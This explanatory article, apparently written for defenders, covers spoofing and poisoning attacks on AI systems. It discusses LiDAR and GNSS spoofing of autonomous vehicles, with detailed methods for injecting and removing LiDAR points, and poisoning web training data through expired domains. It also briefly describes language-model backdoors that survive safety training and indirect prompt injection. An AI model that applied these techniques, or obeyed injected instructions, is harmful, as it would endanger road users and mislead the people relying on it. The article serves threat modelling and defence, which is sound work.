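# Data spoofing and sensor spoofing against AI systems

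## What data spoofing and sensor spoofing are

Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor a false physical signal that it accepts as a real measurement. Data spoofing means supplying false records that a system accepts as genuine, during training or use. Data poisoning is data spoofing that targets training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. In all of these attacks, the attacker falsifies what an AI system takes in without changing its code.

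A self-driving delivery vehicle might carry cameras, radar, a receiver for GNSS (satellite positioning systems, such as GPS and Galileo) and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. A language model is a program that generates text, and its developer might train it on pages from the web. A stranger can point a laser at the vehicle from the roadside, or publish a web page that may end up in the model's training data, without breaking into either system.

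### The path of data in use

On the road, a sensor picks up a signal, the sensor's data are processed and fed to a model, and the vehicle acts on the model's output. Suppose a van is stopped in the delivery vehicle's lane. The LiDAR fires pulses, some bounce off the van, and the sensor converts each round-trip time into a distance, d = ct/2, where t is the travel time and c is the speed of light. The set of three-dimensional points produced in a scan is called a point cloud.

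How LiDAR data is processed depends on the software. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Apollo discards points that lie off the road, sorts the rest into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight features per cell, including the number of points and their mean height. A neural network uses these features to estimate the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Apollo then joins the cells into boxes and tracks the boxes from scan to scan. Finally, a planning module determines whether the vehicle stops, yields or changes lanes.

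An outsider can falsify the signal a vehicle's sensors receive, and the vehicle's own software then carries the error forward. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) models a vehicle that has sensor data z_t at time t, uses it to estimate a state x_t, and computes a control output u_t from that state. The attacker in this model cannot change the vehicle's settings or install software, and can only alter the surroundings or interfere with z_t. The state x_t covers the vehicle's own position and speed as well as the objects around it, so a false satellite signal and a false obstacle can both end in a wrong manoeuvre, even though they enter through different sensors. Spoofing does not always have this effect. When Cao and colleagues tried previously published laser patterns against Apollo's LiDAR processing, none of them produced an obstacle after the neural network step.

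Most vehicles also use sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' readings into one estimate of the surroundings or of position. If the LiDAR reports something five metres ahead and the radar reports an empty road, the software has to resolve the conflict. *Big Bad Data*, a 2018 Breaking Defense article on falsified data in military AI, points out that this kind of disagreement can expose an attack. However, fusion algorithms cannot fully work on readings that are accurate but fake, which is why Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues concentrated on the sensing stage in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*.

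A language model has no physical sensor, but fetched documents can play much the same role as a sensor's signal. In retrieval-augmented generation, which many applications use, software fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. If someone has published a false deadline for filing a tax return and the software fetches that page, the model may well repeat the date. This is data spoofing during use, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

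### The path of data in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones (the loss), and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this a huge number of times. No programmer writes the resulting rules, so a false example changes the weights in the same way a true one does.

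Here the data pass from a source through collection, filtering and training into the model. For the language model, the source is the public web, where anyone can write. An outsider can sometimes change the data at the collection step too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, explains that when a dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content they serve. The developer then filters the data, and the false records have to get through. The later stages of training a language model are also partly open to outsiders, because developers may gather example answers and ratings from large numbers of people.

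*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, represents the poisoned training set as D′ = D ∪ D_p, where D is the clean data and D_p is the attacker's additions. The developer trains on D′ without knowing which records belong to D_p. The survey separately covers the case in which a company outsources all of the training to an untrusted contractor, who controls the model itself and so doesn't need to slip records into the data unnoticed.

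Sensor spoofing becomes data poisoning once someone saves the spoofed readings and trains on them. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that watch for attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because the normal signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can teach the detector to treat a later, real attack as normal. A delivery company that retrains its vehicles on recordings from its own fleet would be exposed to the same kind of attack.

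Two kinds of check apply along both paths: provenance and validation. Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from and what was done to them. For example, a publisher can post a file's cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and compare. Validation means checking whether data are plausible and consistent with other data. For example, it would reject a report that a vehicle is in Marseille one second after it was in Lyon. Each check misses problems that the other might catch. A web page with a perfect provenance record may have been false when it was written, and a small, plausible falsehood easily passes validation.

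### Why the attacker needs no access to the code

Spoofing feeds a system false input through a channel it was built to use, such as light, radio waves or text. The system's builders do not control what arrives through that channel, so the attacker does not need a stolen password, a software bug or another mistake of the kind a conventional break-in depends on. Cao and colleagues write that sensor spoofing attacks "use the same physical channels as the targeted sensor". The attacker touches neither the sensor nor the digital transmission behind it, which makes the attack very hard for the sensor system to recognise. For GPS, Xu and colleagues trace the weakness to the lack of signal authentication. A receiver works out its position from the timing and content of satellite signals, and a stronger counterfeit signal can draw it away from the real ones.

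Similarly, a language model's developer gets a careful historian's page and a forger's page through the same download, in the same format.

Patching the software, encrypting the vehicle's internal network and keeping the model's weights secret are all worth doing, but they don't stop an attacker from feeding the system false data through its sensors or the public web.

### Attacks that resemble spoofing

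Jamming drowns out a real signal without replacing it with a believable false one. Xu and colleagues exclude it from their survey of spoofing because they consider it a crude way to block readings that gives the attacker less control over the vehicle and is generally easy to detect. Dazzling a camera with a laser until the picture turns white counts as jamming, while replaying a recorded laser echo counts as spoofing because the sensor registers the echo as a measurement.

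Stickers on road signs are harder to categorise. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which black and white stickers on real signs caused a classifier to misclassify the signs. Xu and colleagues count such stickers as camera spoofing, but there is good reason to treat them separately, because the camera recorded the stickered signs correctly and the error arose in the model. A defence that checks whether the camera's signal is authentic would therefore not have detected the attack.

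Breaking into a computer is different from data spoofing and sensor spoofing, although it has also been called "spoofing". *AUSA 2020* (Munoz, 2020) reported a US Army scientist's concern about "spoofing the data", then described an attack in which malware modifies the algorithm. Malware requires a way into the machine, and ordinary computer security is the defence against it.

The last related attack is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model reads. Language models receive data and instructions through one channel, so a sentence on a fetched web page can act as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. As in data spoofing, the attacker needs control of a page that the system will fetch. Data spoofing uses that control to misinform the system about the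 world, whereas prompt injection uses it to give the system a different task, such as passing on a user's private messages.

### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the training data, the architecture and any defences. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to get past. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's code, weights or internal workings, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

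Many poisoning attacks labeled "black-box" require partial knowledge of the target. Cinà and colleagues note that these attacks often assume the attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, develop the attack on the substitute, and then use it on the real target. Knowing the data alone can help a lot. Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory told Breaking Defense, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system."

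An attacker's knowledge of a system is also separate from their access to it. Cao and colleagues assumed white-box knowledge of Apollo, arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer the software, but their attacker acts only by shining a laser at the vehicle. Petit and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker, who has read what the device is for but does not know how it works inside. Readers should check which assumption lies behind any published success rate. White-box tests are useful for finding out how bad an attack could get, but less useful for estimating what a stranger at the roadside could do.

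Real attackers may use cruder methods than either. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

### Passing errors and lasting ones

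A false signal causes errors only while it lasts. Once the attacker switches off the laser, the next scans are clean and the model is unchanged, although a vehicle that braked hard on a motorway may already have caused a collision. Poisoning changes the model's weights, and any copy of the model includes that change.

Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into three types by their effect. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse overall, while targeted poisoning makes it wrong about particular inputs the attacker chose in advance. Backdoor poisoning plants behaviour during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, the attacker usually adds training images that contain a small pattern and gives them all the same label. The model learns to associate the pattern with the label, so it assigns that label to any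 image containing the pattern.

Indiscriminate poisoning usually lowers measured accuracy, but a backdoored model can pass the same tests because ordinary test data do not contain the trigger. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in language models persisted through fine-tuning (additional training for a particular use) and safety training. However, the attacker has to alter the training data and later, perhaps years later, put the trigger in the input.

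### A short history

Poisoning predates current AI systems. In 2006 security researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that learned to recognise worms (self-spreading malware), which spoiled the signatures it produced. Two years later another group attacked spam filters with spam full of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block real messages. Cinà and colleagues date the first general mathematical formulation of poisoning to 2012 and the first targeted and backdoor attacks on machine learning to 2017. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was supposed to learn language from its users, learned offensive statements from them.

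Research on laser attacks began separately from the study of neural networks. In 2015 Petit and colleagues presented laboratory attacks on a camera and a LiDAR, using equipment that cost less than 60 dollars. They made the LiDAR register false points, always farther away than the attacking device. According to Cao and colleagues, a second team then produced false points closer than the device, which matter more for a vehicle deciding whether to brake. The 2019 work on Apollo combined the two lines of research by examining what effect false points have once a model has processed them.

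Military officials began discussing spoofing publicly at about the same time. In February 2020, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army seeks ways to defeat artificial intelligence (AI) spoofing attacks* (2020) described the US Army's concern about poisoned training data in facial recognition. That September, *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing* (Reim, 2020) reported the Pentagon's worry that an adversary could make AI programs register targets that do not exist or overlook ones that do. Bruce Draper, who ran a research programme on deception for the defence research agency DARPA, told FlightGlobal that the problem resembled camouflage, a long-standing way of trying to spoof human eyesight.

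RAND, an American research institute, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military applications than academic work implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and cheaper, ordinary methods often work better. This is a good reason not to treat laboratory results as forecasts. But the conclusion concerns only attacks that hide things. Making a delivery vehicle detect an obstacle that isn't there, or putting a false record into a training set, is a different task.

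## Deciding which inputs an outsider could falsify

The first step in protecting a system is to list everything it takes in. Some inputs are easy to forget. The delivery vehicle takes in map updates and customers' orders as well as sensor signals, and the language model takes in people's ratings of its answers as well as web pages. For each input, the defender then answers six questions:

1. Who can write to it?
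2. When can they do so?
3. How long does the false data last?
4. What does it cost the attacker?
5. What does the attacker have to know?
6. What does the system check when the data arrive?

An outsider may be able to falsify inputs at several stages, including after a system enters service. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how their surroundings will change, lists six phases in which an attacker can act: data collection, pretraining, fine-tuning, use, action execution, and updates while the system is running. Attackers have already exploited updates in systems that kept learning from what strangers sent. Vassilev and colleagues describe people who sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mistrain its spam filter. Others submitted slightly different versions of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, so that it would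 misclassify that whole family of ransomware.

*Towards Safe World Models* suggests recording an attack's duration by whether its effect survives a memory refresh or a return to an earlier version of the model. The effect of false training data survives a memory refresh, and returning to an earlier version helps only if the developer trained that version before the false data arrived.

The tables below answer the questions for a plausible version of each example. The costs are rough judgements, and the last column lists checks a developer might have, so an owner would need to replace both with facts about their own system.

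**The delivery vehicle**

| Input | Who can write to it, and when | How long it lasts | Cost | What the attacker must know | Possible check on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Anyone with a line of sight as the vehicle passes | While the laser hits the sensor | Low for parts, higher for aiming at a moving vehicle | The sensor's pulse timing | Comparison with camera and radar |
| Camera | Anyone who can put a light or object near the road | Seconds for a light, days for an object | Very low | What the vehicle reacts to | Comparison with the map and other sensors |
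| Radar | Anyone nearby with a suitable transmitter | While the transmitter is on | Moderate | The radar's signal format | Comparison with camera and LiDAR |
| GNSS | Anyone within radio range | While the transmitter is on, plus recovery time | Moderate | The civilian signal format, which is public | Comparison with wheel and motion sensors |
| Motion sensors and microphones | Anyone close enough to direct sound at them | While the sound plays | Low to moderate | The type of sensor | Comparison with other readings |
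| Map and traffic updates | The supplier, and any public contributors | Until someone corrects the map | Low if the public can contribute | How the supplier accepts reports | A digital signature, which doesn't show that the map is right |
| Delivery orders | Any customer | Until the company cancels the order | The price of a delivery | Nothing special | Address lookup |
| Fleet recordings for retraining | Anyone who can spoof a sensor while the vehicle records | In every model trained on the recordings | That of the sensor attack, probably repeated | That the company retrains on recordings | Filtering before training |
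| Labels on those recordings | Staff at the labelling contractor | In every model trained on the labels | Low for an insider | The labelling instructions | A second person labels a sample |

**The web-trained language model**

| Input | Who can write to it, and when | How long it lasts | Cost | What the attacker must know | Possible check on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone, before the developer collects them | In every model trained on that collection | Almost nothing per page | Which sites the developer collects | Quality filters and removal of duplicates |
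| Pages on a published list of addresses | Whoever owns the domain at download time | As above | Low, since some expired domains are cheap | The list, which is often public | A cryptographic hash, if the publisher supplies one |
| Wikipedia snapshots | Any editor, just before the copy | Perhaps minutes on the site, but permanently in the snapshot | An editor's time | When the copying happens | Volunteer editors, who may be too late |
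| Example answers and ratings | Paid workers, and users who give feedback | In every model trained on them | A worker's or user's time | The task instructions | Agreement between several people |
| Documents fetched during use | Anyone whose page the search returns | While the page stays online | The cost of a website | What users are likely to ask | Search ranking or a list of trusted sites |

### Checking the list against an official taxonomy

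A list made from memory will probably have gaps. The March 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, the current edition of NIST AI 100-2, is a good way to find them. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage: availability (whether the system works at all), integrity (whether its outputs are right) or privacy. For generative systems it adds misuse, in which someone gets around the developer's limits on a model's output. It also lists the capabilities each attack requires, which a defender can compare with the rows of the table.

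Control of training data covers the web pages and fleet recordings. Control of test data covers whatever a finished model receives, which here comes from the vehicle's sensors. "Resource control" is the ability to alter documents that a generative model will read during use. The taxonomy also separates attackers who can choose the labels on training examples from "clean-label" attackers, who can only supply the examples, so the labels have their own row.

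The table still needs rows for two capabilities. The first is query access, the ability to send inputs to the model and see the results. Every user of the language model has it, so users' prompts belong in the table. Someone with query access can also mount an energy-latency attack, which makes a service slow or unavailable by sending inputs that take unusually large amounts of computation to process. The second is control of the model itself. A developer who starts from another company's pretrained model should list that model as an input. A delivery company might use federated learning, in which each vehicle trains a local copy of the model and sends its changes to a central server. That company should list those changes as an input, because one compromised vehicle can send harmful ones.

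The taxonomy also includes source code control, but protecting code is a job for ordinary software security. Privacy attacks take information out of a system, so they need no row. They can still change the "must know" column, because an attacker who reconstructs a model through repeated queries no longer has to attack it without knowing how it works.

The taxonomy is less useful for finding missing sensors. Its index has entries for evasion and several kinds of poisoning but none for sensor spoofing, so the vehicle's owner also needs a survey of sensor attacks, such as the one by Xu and colleagues. NIST's web page for the taxonomy also reports an error on page x, where the index begins, so it is safer to check the chapters too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has a framework that is also meant to help list threats, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial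 attacks against AI systems*.

### Ranking the entries

NIST leaves owners to decide which attacks matter most. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a partly automated way to do so. The owner chooses one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire about how far the conditions for an attack hold, on a scale from zero to one, and how bad the result would be. Software combines the answers with success rates from published experiments on similar systems and ranks the attacks. The team tried it on six applications, including an email security system, and reports that the rankings agreed closely with experts' analysis.

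*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing published success rates across different kinds of attacker or goal. A backdoor that works 90% of the time and a sticker that makes a robot fail 90% of its tasks would not be equally dangerous.

An owner can also rank the table's entries by hand, marking each one high, medium or low for harm and for feasibility. The owner bases the feasibility mark on the answers about access, cost, knowledge and checks, then asks whether an attacker has an easier way to get the same result as each entry near the top.

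Attackers often have a simpler option than mathematically crafted inputs. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of testing products by attacking them, reports that rudimentary methods tricked many vision models and recommends giving priority to simple techniques. Vassilev and colleagues mention a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically crafted inputs, but this assumes that the attacker already has access to the network, which an outsider with only a laser or a website does not have.

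Spoofing the delivery vehicle's LiDAR ranks low on a quiet street, because an attacker could stop the vehicle just as well by stepping into the road, and the harm is a late parcel. The LiDAR entry stays high on a fast road, where a false obstacle could cause a collision and the obvious alternative, throwing something in front of the vehicle, leaves physical evidence. Fleet recordings also deserve a high provisional rank because one corrupted model would go into every vehicle, even if nobody yet knows how many false recordings it would take to corrupt the model.

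For the language model, fetched documents are probably the highest priority. A false page costs little to publish and can take effect the same day, and the attacker can check whether it worked by asking the model a question. If an attacker has a cheaper way to cause the same harm, defending a particular input becomes less urgent, but the harm is still possible, so the cheaper method should go on the list too.

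### How RAND tested attacks that hide objects

The strongest case for ranking some well-known attacks low comes from RAND. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined a military using aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic to search for a valuable vehicle that its enemy wants to keep hidden. AI systems analyse each feed, other software combines the results, and people review the detections. The team assumed that the enemy had to change physical objects or transmitted signals, since anyone who had broken into the network to edit images could do more harm there in other ways.

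They first measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters, using a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 8% against an attacker who knew everything about it, 10% against one who knew the training data and architecture but not the weights, 15% against one who knew only the architecture, 16% against one who knew only the data, and 18% against one who knew none of these. The team stresses that an attacker with less information needs more resources to gather data and build a substitute model. Even so, the results suggest that limited knowledge isn't much of an obstacle, at least when the attacker can alter every pixel of a digital image, as this test allowed.

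The attack was much harder to carry out physically. The researchers attached printed patterns to a Jeep and drove it through high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They had designed the patterns to hide the Jeep from detection models they had full knowledge of. In a digital test, the patterns cut detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, they caused errors at some heights but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a real surveillance distance would require patterns at least the size of football fields.

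They add that, at 30 frames per second, even a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would let the vehicle be seen about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a pattern that fools one will often fool the next, and the real gaps could be much longer.

For radar, they simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on top of vehicles. The detector's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56. For audio, they compared a crafted attack with cruder ones on a system that identified speakers correctly 82% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70% under the crafted attack, 56% with added static and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The comparison is a little unfair to the crafted attack, which its inventors had designed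 to fool transcription, not speaker identification. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples, which is another reason to be cautious about ranking attacks by published success rates.

Finally, the team argues that combining sensors helps, since a printed pattern that fools a camera would not fool a radar, although a simple majority vote between sensors may not be enough. RAND bases its low estimate of the risk on these results and arguments.

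### How far the argument carries over to spoofing

RAND studied inputs crafted to exploit a model, but many spoofing attacks don't depend on the model's internals. To add false points to a LiDAR scan, an attacker needs the format and timing of the sensor's signal, which they might learn by buying the same sensor. To poison a model trained on web data, they may need only a public list of its data sources. Knowing the software can still help, as it helped Cao and colleagues attack Apollo.

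The distance problem mostly disappears as well. RAND's patterns failed because the camera was far above them, but someone attacking a delivery vehicle can wait at a bend a few metres from its sensors. The attacker's main difficulty is then aiming at a moving target.

RAND's remedy is also less promising against spoofing. Zhang and colleagues argue that a defender who discovers an attack can retrain the model on examples of it, so that the attack works only once. Retraining did work for the reflectors. But if a spoofed echo is identical to a parked van's, a model trained to ignore it would also learn to ignore parked vans.

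RAND acknowledges that radar transmitters could put false information anywhere in a radar image and deceive people as well as AI, but leaves this to a separate study because it exploits the radar rather than the model. This is sensor spoofing, and for a driverless vehicle the result may be as bad as that of an attack on the model. RAND also left out decoys, partly for lack of time and money, and its experiments did not cover poisoned training data. The study is good evidence against ranking printed camouflage highly, and its question about cheaper methods applies to any attack.

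Some military researchers are more worried about what an adversary can learn from data. Sadler's warning to Breaking Defense is about blind spots, which an adversary can work out from a system's training data. The article adds that good data is scarce, so many organisations share the same datasets, which gives an adversary a head start. In RAND's test, an attacker who knew the training data lowered the classifier's accuracy by only another two to five percentage points. However, that test measured how well an attacker could compute pixel changes, and exploiting a blind spot can be much simpler. If the delivery company's recordings contain no snow, an attacker who has seen them knows to choose a snowy day. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend protecting training data and the model's weights.

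In a December 2025 article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Shaza Arif warns that tampered data can also impair systems that combine several sources, and recommends using independent kinds of sensor so that one attack does not disable everything. Arif argues about what could happen and offers no new experiments. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, rates attacks on AI components as high in consequence and calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, "probably most", of them. That advice is reasonable only for attacks that begin with a break-in.

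The delivery company can keep its recordings private, but the language model's developer uses the public web and should assume that an attacker knows the sources. For those rows of the table, security depends on who can write to the source and on what the developer checks before training.

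## Checking laser and radar distance sensors

LiDAR and radar calculate distance from the time a signal takes to return, so an attacker who sends a signal at the wrong time can produce a wrong distance. The delivery vehicle needs these distances to detect obstacles and, in many designs, to locate itself on a map.

### How a LiDAR measures distance

A LiDAR calculates distance from the round-trip time of each infrared pulse, using the formula d = ct/2. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so the echo from a van 30 metres ahead arrives after 200 nanoseconds. If the LiDAR accepts a different pulse 100 nanoseconds later, the van appears 45 metres away, because the extra 30 metres of travel adds 15 metres to the calculated distance. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds before the real echo would put the van at 15 metres.

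A LiDAR determines each point's direction from where it was aiming when it fired. An attacker can therefore move a point nearer or farther along that line, but not off it. To create a false car, they have to send a correctly timed pulse for each of the many directions in which a real car would reflect light.

A LiDAR receiver registers how much light arrives and when, but nothing in an ordinary pulse identifies its source. If a pulse from another source has a wavelength the receiver accepts, arrives while the LiDAR is listening and is stronger than the real echo, it produces the same kind of electrical signal as an echo, and the LiDAR records a point. It is not difficult for an attacker to send a stronger pulse, because the attacker's laser shines straight at the sensor, while the LiDAR's own light scatters off an object and only a little of it returns. To tell the two apart, the LiDAR needs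 another check, such as whether the pulse matches a firing time or pattern that an outsider could not have predicted.

### Adding false points

The simplest way to add false points is to record the LiDAR's pulse and send it back. Petit and colleagues did this in 2015, and their false points always lay beyond the attacking device because a relayed pulse arrives later than an echo from the device would. To create a closer obstacle, the attacker's pulse must reach the LiDAR before that echo would. This is possible if the LiDAR always scans in the same order, because the attacker can pick up one pulse with a light detector and calculate when the next ones will leave.

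For years researchers tested this method only on the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured attacks on nine LiDARs. With better optics and electronics, they added more than 6,000 fake points across about 80 degrees on the VLP-16. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans.

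An attacker who can fake all the points of a car doesn't need to know anything about the target's neural network. Earlier equipment could add only about 200 points in a chosen shape, while a nearby car produces about 2,000, so Cao and colleagues had to search for small patterns that exploited weaknesses in Apollo's network.

However, Sato and colleagues could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, because the assumption behind the earlier injection attacks did not hold for the other eight sensors. Two of these were older Velodyne models that fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is too wide to spoof one laser without also spoofing its neighbour, so the false points appear in groups at the same distance. The six newer models either vary the timing of their pulses or, in the case of the Hesai XT32, appear to mark them with a "fingerprint", a varying gap between two pulses.

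The table gives the number of points affected on the seven LiDARs in the main comparison. The removal figures come from an attack that doesn't need to predict the sensor's timing.

| LiDAR | Year | Points added | Could the attacker choose the shape? | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 2016 | 6,523 | Yes | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | 2017 | 9,711 | No | 8,778 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | 2019 | 28 | No | 28 |
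| Intel RealSense L515 | 2019 | 321 | No | about 206,000 |
| Livox Horizon | 2020 | 19,182 | No | about 19,200 |
| Hesai XT32 | 2020 | 113 | No | 113 |
| Robosense Helios 5515 | 2021 | 3,203 | No | 4,108 |

The counts cannot be used to rank the sensors, because some produce far more points per scan than others. The Ouster's count was low partly because it uses an unusual wavelength, and the team could not buy a powerful enough laser to match it. That protection would disappear if such lasers became common. The Intel sensor also uses an unusual wavelength, but it has no filter to block other light, so the team's ordinary laser worked on it.

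Scattered points can still fool the software that detects objects. Sato and colleagues added simulated false cars to recorded scans and ran five detectors on the results. When the points were as accurate as on the VLP-16, the detectors reported a car in 80 to 100% of cases. When varying pulse times scattered the points, each detector's average fell to between 16 and 34%.

The training data mattered even more than the detector's design. The PointPillars detector reported the scattered cars 100% of the time after training on the public nuScenes dataset, but 16% of the time after training on Waymo's dataset and 10% after training on Apollo's. The nuScenes version reported a car from as few as ten points, so it was easy to fool with false cars but hard to fool by removing points from real ones. The Waymo and Apollo versions had the opposite weakness. An owner who retrains a detector to ignore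 false obstacles should therefore check that hiding real ones hasn't become easier.

### Hiding real objects

To hide an object, an attacker must stop the LiDAR from recording its echoes at the right distance. In 2017 researchers did this with a strong, continuous laser beam, but they hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres wide, for less than four seconds. A later method made the object's points appear almost no distance from the sensor. Many LiDARs discard points that close because their short-range measurements are unreliable, so the object vanishes. This method needs precise timing and fails on LiDARs with unpredictable pulses.

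Sato and colleagues introduced a cruder method, high-frequency removal, which fires pulses faster than the LiDAR does. At least one false pulse therefore arrives in each listening period, no matter when the period begins. If the attacker fires f pulses per second, the false distance is random, between zero and c/(2f), where c is the speed of light. Points on a car's surface scatter along the sensor's lines of sight, and the detector no longer finds a car shape.

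High-frequency removal is close to jamming because it replaces the car with noise rather than a believable alternative. Each false point still counts as sensor spoofing, because the LiDAR records the false pulse as a measurement. The noise has a distinctive speckled pattern, so software may be able to detect the attack.

The method worked on far more sensors than drawing false cars did. It removed thousands of points on five of the seven sensors in the table. It failed on the Ouster for lack of a suitable laser and nearly failed on the fingerprinted Hesai. In an outdoor test, five real cars disappeared from the output of Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

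The team then applied the measured effects in a simulator, where a vehicle running Apollo drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. With the effects measured on either Velodyne or the Robosense, the vehicle hit the car in all ten trials whenever the attack began at least 18 metres away. When the attack began at 10 metres, the vehicle stopped in time in all but one of the trials. With the effects measured on the Hesai XT32, the vehicle never crashed, even though the attack sometimes made the detector miss the car in single scans. Apollo tracks objects over time, so an occasional miss was probably not enough to make it lose track of the car.

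### Attacks on a moving vehicle

In all of these physical experiments, the LiDAR stood still, at most about ten metres from the attacker. Aiming at a passing vehicle is much harder. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) tested whether this difficulty protects vehicles on the road.

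A LiDAR constantly emits light, which an attacker can use to locate it. The team used an infrared camera to find that light and a motor to keep the attacking laser pointed at the LiDAR. They set up the device two metres from the lane on a private, straight, flat road. A pedestrian stood ten metres from the device, also two metres from the lane. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards the device and the pedestrian at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device.

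At 60 km/h, high-frequency removal hid the pedestrian from the Livox Horizon's detector in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away. The team gives 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, not counting the driver's or computer's reaction time. Higher speeds did not make the attack less successful.

They also designed an adaptive attack on LiDARs with fingerprinted pulses. Such a sensor accepts a pair of pulses if the gap between them is correct to within some tolerance, T_α. If the attacker's pulses are T_A apart, the chance that one falls close enough is at most min(1, T_α/T_A), so firing faster succeeds more often. But rapid firing makes the laser overheat and lose power. The team therefore fired only while the LiDAR was scanning the direction of the object they wanted to hide, and let the laser cool for the rest of each rotation. In stationary tests, this removed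 at least 96% of the points in the target area on two fingerprinted LiDARs, the Hesai XT32 and AT128, compared with about 20% for the older method. The XT32's perfect record in the earlier simulations therefore shows only that it withstood an attack that wasn't designed to get past fingerprinting.

The road results for the AT128 are weaker than they first appear, because the detector sometimes missed the pedestrian even without an attack. Sato and colleagues report the attack's success rate and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack. Subtracting the second figure from 100% gives the share of cases the detector would have missed anyway.

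| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon: missed under attack at 60 km/h | Horizon: missed without attack | AT128: missed under attack at 60 km/h | AT128: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
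| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

For the Horizon, the attack caused nearly all the misses in the range that matters for braking. For the AT128, it had a large effect beyond 40 metres but no visible effect between 20 and 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack. The team attributes the drop in the attack's success to its own receiver, which often failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not trigger the attack. It expects a better receiver to fix this but hasn't shown that it would. The attack on the AT128 could still be dangerous, because a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h that first detects a pedestrian at 30 metres has very little time to react.

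Adding points while the car was moving at speed also worked, but only on the older VLP-32c. The team created a false wall that had about 250 points when the car was 50 to 60 metres from it and about 1,000 at 20 to 30 metres. A false wall needs to appear only briefly to cause hard braking, but an attacker hiding an object has to keep the laser on target for many scans in a row.

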